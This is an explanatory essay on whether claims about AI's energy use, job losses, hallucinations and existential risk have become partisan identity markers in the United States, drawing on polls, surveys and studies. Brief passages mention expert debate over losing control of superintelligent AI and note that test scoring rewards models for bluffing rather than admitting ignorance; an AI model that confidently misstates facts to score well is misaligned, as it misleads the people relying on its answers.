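# Why factual claims about AI harms become partisan identity markers

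## What makes a factual claim an identity marker?

The use of artificial intelligence (AI) has spread quickly since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and so has argument about the damage it may do. Four claims are common: that AI uses too much energy and water, that it destroys jobs, that it is too unreliable to trust, and that it could end humanity or permanently take control away from people. Each is partly a matter of fact. Yet in the United States, where most research on the subject comes from, beliefs about these claims have begun to differ by party, and some people now treat a view on AI's harms as a sign of which side somebody is on.

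A factual claim is an identity marker when a person's belief about it signals which group they belong to, so that changing the belief would hurt their standing in that group. Claims about climate change are the familiar example. Establishing whether claims about AI harms have also become identity markers takes care, because people can disagree about AI, even along party lines, for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

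### Fact and value in the four claims

How much electricity data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI) use in a year is a factual question, with an answer in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). Whether that is too much depends on what people get in return, what else they would do with the power and how much they mind the pollution. People can therefore agree on the figure but disagree about whether it is too much, or agree that it is too much while having very different figures in mind. The same is true of water, except that a litre matters more in a dry county than in a wet one.

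A survey question about jobs can come close to pure fact. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed a Gallup panel in which American workers estimated how likely their own job was to disappear within five years because of technology or AI. Those estimates are forecasts that events will prove right or wrong. Whether cheaper goods would make up for the lost jobs and whether the government should compensate the people who lose them are separate questions that no forecast will settle.

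The factual part of the reliability claim is an error rate, which varies with the model and the task. It counts hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. Trust also depends on how serious a mistake would be. One error in fifty may be acceptable to someone drafting a birthday speech but intolerable to a pharmacist.

Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is the hardest of the four to handle in this way. Claims about it are true or false, but nobody can check them by counting past cases, so estimates rest on argument. It is also the claim the public most associates with alignment research, the work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The best-known statement on the risk, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After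 a Public Event* (2026), reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A person who rejects that sentence may think the risk is nil, or may think it is real but less pressing than other problems. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the sentence, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did a year later. The difference could reflect views on whether the risk exists or on how much priority it deserves.

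People do not necessarily separate their concern about a risk from their factual beliefs about it. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan combined a rating of how serious a risk global warming poses with answers to factual questions, such as whether temperatures are rising and whether humans are the cause. The combined scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. (Alpha runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent a set of answers is; 0.70 is the usual minimum for an acceptable scale.) Polls about concern are therefore a poor guide to factual belief alone, and many of the available polls on AI measure concern.

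### Gaps, sorting, polarization and packages

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. If 60% of a town's Democrats and 45% of its Republicans want a cycle lane on the main street, the gap is 15 points.

Sorting happens when people's views line up more closely with their party, even if nobody's views become more extreme. Suppose the town's Republican cyclists become Democrats, while Democrats who dislike the lane become Republicans. The gap between the parties widens even though nobody has changed their mind about cycling. Polarization is the movement of groups' views away from each other. For example, residents who used to be indifferent to the lane come to love it or hate it.

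In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina uses a small invented electorate to show the difference exactly. The table follows his example and adds a last column with the partisan gap in each case.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap in share of liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
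| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |

In this example, the gap reflects sorting, not polarization. Fiorina thinks most of the change in the American public since the 1970s has been sorting. Abramowitz (2013) replied in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* that this view is far from the consensus among scholars of public opinion, and that ordinary voters have polarized too. A widening gap in opinion about AI does not by itself mean that anyone's opinion has hardened.

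A package is a set of claims that people tend to accept or reject together, even though none of them implies the others. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage probably also wants stricter gun control, though it is hard to say why one should lead to the other.

Everyday habits can be identity markers even when they have nothing to do with belief. In *Politicultural Linking*, a review of research on how people guess each other's politics, Scaduto (2025) gives the example of people associating lattes with liberals. Scaduto adds that people who know about such associations may avoid the other side's habits for fear of giving the wrong impression.

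Kahan's work on evolution extends the idea to factual belief. About 2,000 Americans answered, true or false, whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and also took a test of science and reasoning. Among people of average science comprehension, about 80% of the less religious and 30% of the more religious were likely to answer "true". Ignorance does not explain the difference, since a religious person in the top 1% for comprehension had a 79% chance of solving a very hard probability problem but a 23% chance of giving the scientific answer on evolution. When the question began with the words "according to the theory of evolution", the difference between the religious and the non-religious disappeared. Religious respondents knew the scientific answer, so their responses to the original question reflected their identity rather than their knowledge.

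A factual claim can be an identity marker even when the person making it sincerely believes it. Some survey respondents do give answers that show loyalty to their side and not what they believe, which researchers call expressive responding. But *The Signaling Mind*, a philosopher's summary of a book in progress, describes some beliefs as both genuine and signals, in that other people detect them and treat the believer differently, whether or not they come to agree.

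### Why a gap alone proves little

Democrats and Republicans differ in many ways besides politics. In the Gallup panel, 57% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans had a college education, and the Democrats were on average four years younger. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use of AI at work. Differences in education and jobs, rather than in attitudes to the technology, may explain this gap. When Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and when they also compared people within the same occupations and industries, it reversed.

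Age can have a similar effect. Axios (2026) reported a Harris poll in which 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, the least worried generation. Younger voters lean left, so age will explain some of the party gap on jobs, but it cannot explain much. Only nine points separate the most and least worried generations, so age alone could not produce a party gap wider than that, and its effect would be smaller because each party contains people of every age.

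News sources are harder to account for. People who follow different outlets hear about different harms, so they may disagree in good faith. But they also choose outlets partly for political reasons, so an analyst who adjusts for news sources risks removing part of the process under study.

### Four tests

Calling a claim about AI an identity marker would be justified if four conditions held together. First, partisan groups differ in whether they believe the claim. Second, people who believe it also tend to believe certain other claims, even though the claims don't imply one another. Third, people's beliefs about it depend more on who is speaking than on the evidence. Fourth, other people infer which group someone belongs to from whether they believe it.

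**The groups differ.** This should mean they still differ after accounting for education, work and age. One AI claim has recently come close to meeting this test. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans in the Gallup panel were statistically indistinguishable in how they rated the risk to their own jobs. By the first quarter of 2026, a small gap of 4.2 points had opened, and Bloom and Makridis identify it as the one difference that is hard to explain by who belongs to each party.

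One mark of such claims is that people who accept one tend to accept the others, even when the claims are unrelated. It is hard to say when claims are unrelated. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, calls issues orthogonal if a position on one does not commit a person to any position on the others. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, finds this too loose, since views on public health care and public schooling are plainly connected although neither commits anyone to the other. Hedden instead counts two beliefs A and B as unrelated if they are probabilistically independent, P(A | B) = P(A), given only the evidence that bears directly on them and leaving aside who believes what.

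By that standard, some pairs of AI claims are unrelated and some are not. How much water data centres evaporate has no bearing on whether a chatbot invents court cases. But job losses and existential risk share a premise, that AI will become very capable, so a person who accepts it has reason to take both seriously. Unreliability makes job losses less likely, because an employer has less reason to replace staff with a system that keeps making mistakes. It is more compatible with existential risk, because an unreliable system in charge of something important is dangerous. So fearing both job losses and extinction is weak evidence that a person adopted the two beliefs as a package. Being sure both that AI cannot do the work and that it will take the work is better evidence, though even those beliefs are consistent if managers replace staff with systems that cannot do their jobs.

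The usual measure is constraint, or how well one of a person's beliefs predicts their others. Joshi reports a survey of 406 paid online participants in which support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the view that the police unfairly target African Americans, about as closely as height and weight correlate among male students. Another method is latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups by their pattern of answers. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives an early indication of constraint in beliefs about AI. Among 1,800 Americans, answers on job losses, loss of control, military escalation and existential threat formed a single scale with an alpha of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 between any two answers. But all four statements are warnings, so general pessimism or a habit of agreeing with survey statements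 would produce some of that correlation. Alpha also doesn't show whether the answers are linked to party.

Joshi and Hedden disagree about what clustering shows. Joshi argues that if one camp were right about a whole range of unrelated questions, the other would have to be reliably wrong about all of them, which is hard to explain, so partisans on both sides should lower their confidence. Hedden replies with a model in which people think for themselves and do slightly better than chance. If each person has a 60% chance of being right on each of four claims, 13% of people would get all four right, 8.6% would show any given pattern with one mistake, and 2.6% would get all four wrong. The most common pattern is the true one, even though nobody has followed anyone else. But in this model one answer doesn't help predict another, so constraint would be zero. Hedden also accepts that a second, opposed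 cluster probably consists of people following an opinion leader. Two opposed camps on unrelated questions are therefore a reason to suspect that at least one of them is relying on something other than the evidence, but they don't show which one.

**Beliefs respond to who is speaking more than to evidence.** Testing for this takes experiments. A researcher could show people an estimate of data centres' electricity use, randomly vary both the size of the estimate and the party of the politician citing it, and see which changes opinion more. Citing the estimate gives an elite cue, a signal from a politician, party or prominent figure about which position their side holds. Joshi quotes Cohen's conclusion, from experiments published in 2003, that people's attitudes to a welfare policy depended almost entirely on which party they were told backed it, whatever its content. Participants denied that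 this had influenced them but expected it to influence their opponents.

Two explanations from psychology are motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, and identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group. But people can follow a speaker without doing either. Few people can audit a power grid, so it is sensible to rely on a source with a good record. The test is therefore comparative, since a trusted speaker should count for something but strong evidence should count for more.

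**Other people infer group membership from the belief.** Americans do this with political opinions in general. Barber and Pope (2022), in *Groups, Behaviors, and Issues as Cues of Partisan Attachments in the Public*, asked people to guess the party of individuals described in randomly generated biographies. Respondents relied more on issue positions than on social groups or behaviour, with sexual orientation a partial exception. Yet issues had much less to do with the respondents' own party loyalties. Myers (2023), in *Issues, Groups, or Idiots?*, likewise found in a nationally representative survey of 2,909 people that partisan stereotypes centre on issue positions and ideological labels.

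The evidence that claims about AI are identity markers is so far mostly anecdotal. The title of Day's (2026) article in *The American Conservative*, *The Left Is Right About AI*, only makes sense if readers already associate a view of AI with the left. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a left that has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore the technology. Two commentators don't represent the public, and a direct test would add AI claims to biographies like Barber and Pope's. People may also be wrong about who holds a belief, though it can still work as a marker, with all the social cost that involves. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an experiment with 500 partisans, reports that Democrats underestimated Republicans' interest in green products by about one and a half standard deviations, enough to mistake the average Republican,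 who was moderately in favour, for an opponent. Republicans' error about Democrats was a sixth as large.

### Camps other than the parties

The groups in these tests can be factions in the debate over AI as well as Democrats and Republicans. *AI Factions*, Gage's guide for political organisers, lists six and treats vocabulary as a sign of which one a person belongs to. "Safety", for instance, means extinction risk to people in AI safety, the research community focused on severe risks from capable systems, but bias and discrimination to people in AI ethics, the community focused on present harms such as bias and labour exploitation. The journalist Casey Newton has divided critics into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and it sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objects that Newton misdescribes both the people and their views.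 If anything like Newton's division exists, though, the claims that AI is unreliable and that it poses an existential risk mark rival camps, and a voter who accepts both claims belongs to neither.

The tests can also give different results for different claims, and even for two questions on the same subject. In a CNBC poll quoted in *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026), 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes to data centres had become more polarized in just six months. Yet *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a young Virginia Republican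 who valued the centres for keeping the country competitive, worried about their electricity use, and apparently saw no conflict with being a Republican.

In February 2026 Kyle Saunders, who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI, judged that the public had not yet sorted into hardened camps on AI as it has on climate or abortion. He later revisited that view in *AIPolitics 19*. Kahan's climate data indicate how much further opinion on AI would have to divide to match climate. In that 2014 sample, people's ratings of the risk from global warming correlated with their left-right outlook at 0.65. The correlation between their party and their ideology was 0.64, so a pollster could have learned about as much about someone's politics by asking about global warming as by asking about party or ideology.

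## What does the evidence say about the four disputed harms?

The quality of the evidence on the four harms varies widely. Engineers can meter the electricity a chatbot uses, statistical agencies count jobs, and testers can mark a model's answers right or wrong, but nobody can measure the chance that AI will end humanity. On each harm, people who worry about it and people who play it down can both point to something true, though some popular claims are wrong.

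### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, publishes the totals that most people quote. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects about 950 by 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects about 1,000 for 2030. The agency attributes the rise mainly to AI, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

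These totals include the data centres that run email, online banking and video streaming. The IEA (2026) expects centres built mainly for AI to more than triple their consumption by 2030, to about 465 terawatt-hours. That implies they used less than 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, under a third of the 485 used by all data centres. Conventional data centres also run some AI, so AI's exact share is uncertain, but quoting the full 485 as AI's consumption overstates it considerably.

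In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a single ChatGPT request used about 3 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes, and that figure is still cited. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and concluded that most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. For example, Google's median text prompt in 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours counting the whole server, spare machines and cooling, but 0.10 counting only the active chips. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems now agree within a factor of 1.8. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, compares the electricity used by ten simple questions to about ten seconds of microwaving.

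Other uses of AI need far more. The table gives Bahi's typical values.

| Task | Electricity (watt-hours) | Equivalent in short chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 |
| One generated image | 1.2 | about 4 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length | 4.7 | about 14 |
| One short video clip | 124 | about 365 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | about 440 |

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. One task can involve hundreds of calls to the underlying model.

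A question to a chatbot uses almost no electricity, but data centres together use as much as a medium-sized country. Suppose all 330 million people in the United States asked a chatbot 20 short questions every day. At 0.34 watt-hours per question, each person would use 6.8 watt-hours a day, or about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, and the whole country would use about 0.8 terawatt-hours a year. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, so the questions would equal less than half of one percent of the data centres' total.

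If the same 330 million people instead delegated one task a day to a coding agent, they would use about 18 terawatt-hours a year, a tenth of the 2023 total. Few people use agents that heavily, but the comparison shows that energy use depends more on what people do with AI than on how many people use it. The IEA calculated that ten billion requests a day worldwide, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data-centre consumption. The agency then asked what the companies' planned capacity is for, if text chat needs so little of it. It is probably for training, video, agents and business use, but no company that discloses its energy per request has published a breakdown.

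Estimates for agents are also much less certain. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding assistant Claude Code, covering 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Almost 95% of those tokens were earlier conversation and code that the model re-read from a stored copy. EcoLogits, an existing calculator, counts only the text a model writes and gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. The researchers' own method also counts re-reading and gives about 250. Per task, the two estimates are roughly 13 and 330 watt-hours, and nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long. Bahi's estimate of 150 watt-hours falls between them, but it also comes from token counts.

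The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total energy use keeps rising because more people use AI and use it for tasks that need more energy. The agency projects that total use will double even with large efficiency gains.

### Grids, bills and water

Global averages understate data centres' share of electricity use in some places. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but as much as 20–30% in the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, but slightly less than a tenth of global growth.

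Grid operators have to plan for projects that may never be built. In Texas, requests to connect large loads, about three quarters of them data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85. In Alberta, requests exceeded the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap. Developers will build only some of these projects, so a campaigner who adds up all the requests will greatly overstate how much electricity the projects will use.

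Whether data centres raise household bills depends on the grid. Where supply is tight, new demand forces utilities to build power stations and lines, and other customers may pay part of the cost, depending on what regulators decide. Where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more units of electricity and can lower prices. The IEA compares this to an airline that can cut fares on a route with reliably full planes. It also says that data centres often ask for larger connections than they initially need, which leaves utilities unsure how much to build.

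So the evidence supports critics' claims about particular regions and American demand growth, and defenders' claims about the world total. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would still be about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. The evidence contradicts the popular idea that everyday questions to chatbots are driving the growth.

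Water figures are scarcer. Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* cites Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini prompt, which is about five drops, or about two litres a year at 20 prompts a day. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Even if the full amount were ten times higher, the claim that each question uses a bottle of water would overstate it by a factor of well over a hundred.

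The best-known error appears in *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 or so residents. That is as much as 88 million people would use, more than four times the population of Chile. The blogger Andy Masley challenged the comparison in late 2025, and Hao acknowledged that cubic metres had been mistaken for litres. With the units corrected, the data centre's maximum water use was comparable to the town's. That is still a serious matter in a dry region, and residents had opposed the project for that reason.

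### Jobs

Official job counts are good, but they do not record why a job disappeared or why an employer never advertised one. Three studies from 2026 illustrate the difficulty of attributing changes in employment to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

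These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three teams measured different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how many young people have jobs, the French economists at permanent hires and total headcount, and the Canadians at hiring. A real loss for new entrants may not show up in total headcount. If a company with 1,000 employees normally recruits 30 young people a year and halves that number, youth recruitment falls by 50% but the workforce shrinks by only 1.5%, too little to distinguish from normal yearly variation. If it fills those posts with experienced people instead, headcount does not change.

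The results also depend on which jobs are compared. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and employers who expect a slowdown usually stop recruiting juniors first. That would reduce youth hiring in every kind of job, as happened in Canada. The American and French studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, which accounts for a general slowdown but not one that hit software and other exposed industries harder. Exposure is also an estimate of which tasks AI could do, and employers in an exposed occupation may not be using AI. Permanent contracts are harder to end in France than in the United States, so French employers have more reason to adjust by not hiring.

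People who worry about AI taking jobs and people who don't can both cite accurate findings. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind in the United States, and French employers are hiring fewer of them, but none of the three studies found a general loss of jobs. On this evidence, the claim that AI has already put masses of people out of work is false. Most of the public argument, however, is about whether it will do so in the future.

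### Hallucination

Hallucination rates depend on the model, the task and the scoring method, and changing any one of these can change the rate severalfold.

Many developers have used SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, limited to ones that an earlier OpenAI model got wrong at least some of the time, so it is much harder than everyday use. GPT-4o, then the company's main model, answered 38% correctly, got 61% wrong and declined 1%. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on the same questions.

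Permission to say "I don't know" has an effect of similar size. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring rewards bluffing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so guessing always pays. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain amount confident, say *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* at 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is right with probability *p* expects to score

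*p* − 3(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%.

OpenAI's summary of that work compared two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A smaller version of GPT-5 declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model was slightly better on accuracy, the usual measure, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

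A model that can search the web can still give wrong answers, because it can misread or misattribute what it finds. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The most common fault was missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing, which SimpleQA doesn't measure. SimpleQA's questions each have one short answer that is easy to look up, so they are a very different test from a question like "what is happening in this election?"

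These results are from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so they show how test conditions affect the error rate better than they show how often chatbots are wrong today. Critics can fairly say that models have confidently stated falsehoods and that the industry's own scoring encouraged this, while defenders can point out that search and permission to abstain remove most of the errors on some tests. The 61% is not the share of all chatbot answers that are false, because the test's writers selected its questions for difficulty.

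### Existential risk

Evidence about existential risk consists of arguments, experiments on current AI systems whose results may or may not apply to future ones, and surveys of what informed people believe. The surveys get the most attention in public debate.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median answer was 10%. Extinction by one route cannot be more likely than extinction by all routes, which means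 many of these numbers cannot have come from careful calculation.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests on other subjects, gave much lower figures. In a tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments, but the two groups ended up about as far apart as they had started.

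Forecasters who have been accurate on other topics may not be accurate about AI. The tournament also asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and systems from two companies did it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, which weakens any argument that relies on AI arriving slowly. It is less relevant to whether capable AI would be dangerous.

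Researchers have also tried adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group's estimate had changed much. Over a thousand years, though, the worried group put the chance of some extremely bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become very powerful and how quickly the world would then change.

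These surveys give both people who worry about extinction and sceptics accurate points to cite. A large share of AI researchers take the possibility seriously, and even committed sceptics do not put the probability at zero, but the estimates differ more than a hundredfold and none rests on an observed frequency. The surveys contradict both the claim that only cranks believe in the risk and the claim that experts agree AI will probably kill everyone.

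### Where expert arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether these disagreements among informed people are about facts, predictions or values. They used nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features interviews, often two to three hours long, with AI researchers, executives and other public figures.

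They had language models do the reading. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately at each stage, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and broke the argument into conclusions and premises. Each premise had one of five types:

- factual, about how things are now or have been;
- forecast, about what will happen;
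- causal, about what leads to what;
- definitional, about what a word covers;
- evaluative, about what is good or bad.

The models also filled in premises that a speaker had relied on without stating. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a subject with every pessimistic one. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions made 9,182 pairs, after removing those in which both conclusions came from the same guest. The researchers used the models to judge whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair. The models judged that 82% of the pairs on existential risk conflicted, compared with 37% on jobs. For the conflicting pairs, the researchers used the models to find premises that contradicted each other and to judge which disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled another one.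 Koçak and colleagues call those that would not disappear root disagreements.

One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligent system permanently. The models found seven contradictions between them and traced four to different forecasts about whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two underlying disagreements were about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain one that went wrong, and whether the history of people developing countermeasures to new technologies applies when a single failure could be final. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable.

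Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about the causal questions of whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will find new work without help. They also disagree about the values question of how much is owed to people hurt by a change that benefits people on average.

Each cell in the table of overall results gives the share of root disagreements that were of that type, followed in brackets by that type's share of all the premises the two sides used. If people disagreed at random, the two numbers would match.

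| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

Guests often discussed facts but disagreed about them comparatively little. On jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, typically whether new kinds of work will replace the old as they have before. Optimists most often argued that automating routine tasks moves people up to better ones. Pessimists argued either that the gains will go to a few or that AI can also do mental work, which leaves displaced workers with no better work to move into.

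Values played a larger part in the debate about whether AI companions are good for human relationships, where a third of the disagreements were evaluative. But that debate was small, and the difference from chance was not statistically significant.

The study has serious limits. One interviewer chose which speakers to invite, and most were experts or people close to the field. The analysis covers what they said in public, and most of them were not replying to each other. The models supplied about a third of the causal premises, which the speakers had left unstated. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, after an earlier version had done less well. Their check did not cover the later stages, in which the models decided which premises conflicted and which conflicts were roots.

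The labels are also less certain than the percentages suggest. For example, the models classed the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy over historical countermeasures as factual, though it is about whether the past is a guide to the future. Reclassifying such cases would make forecasts and causes even more prominent, so the main finding probably holds. The adversarial collaboration also supports it. Participants had weeks to bring out hidden differences in values, but the differences that emerged were over forecasts and causes.

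Koçak and colleagues did not study electricity or hallucination. Their results are also not direct evidence about voters, who know much less about the subject and may disagree for other reasons.

### Why forecasts leave room for loyalty

The wider the range of answers the evidence allows, the further people can lean towards their own side without contradicting it. The main estimates of the energy used for a short chat answer differ by less than a factor of two, and a person who insists on 3 watt-hours is out of date. The range is wider for agents, where two defensible methods gave results that differed by a factor of 25. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried and sceptical groups' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150, and no measurement available today could have shown either group to be wrong.

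Forecasts also depend on the choice of precedent. People who want reassurance about jobs can compare AI with the tractor and the spreadsheet, while people who want to be alarmed can say that no earlier machine could reason. We can't tell from past data alone which comparison is right, so most people rely on someone they trust, and whom they trust often depends on their politics. Forecasters who are wrong about 2100 will also face no consequences for decades. In the podcast data, guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than other guests. They may know more, they may have joined the industry because they were already optimistic, or they may find pessimism awkward at work. Their arguments alone aren't enough to determine which.

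Measurement does not fully protect a claim from becoming partisan. Americans' beliefs about climate change still follow their politics, even though thermometers record the warming. People can also dispute what to count, as they do with data centres and AI. But people who want to be accurate can check a claim against a measurement, or a short-term forecast against the outcome once its date arrives, as with the forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now rooted in forecasts and causes may become conflicts of identity before the evidence comes in.

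The party gap that Bloom and Makridis could not easily attribute to other factors also concerned a forecast. Workers surveyed in early 2026 estimated the risk to their own jobs over the next five years, and they will not know until 2031 whether they were right. This fits the argument, though one small gap cannot establish it.

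## How far apart are the parties on AI harms?

On most AI questions in 2026 American polls, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, often by 10 to 25 points. In 2023, Republicans were the more worried party. The gap depends heavily on the harm and the wording of the question, and on a few questions there is no gap.

### The reversal since 2021

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports the answers by party, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the Republican share was higher. By 2023, the shares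 were 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. In June 2025, they were 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans.

Between 2023 and 2025, Democrats became more worried about AI and Republicans less, but the two changes nearly cancelled out in the national total. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was then 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years.

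Most of the Republican decline probably came from people changing their minds rather than from sorting, in which worried Republicans stop calling themselves Republicans. Of every 100 Republicans in 2023, 59 were more concerned than excited. For departures alone to bring that share down to 50%, 18 of those 59 would have had to leave the party within two years, and no unworried Republicans could have left.

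Around the crossing point, a person's party was a poor predictor of how worried they were about AI. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes tools and research on reasoning, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. All the characteristics in the study's model together explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

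By September 2026 the parties had moved apart again, and Democrats were now more worried. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

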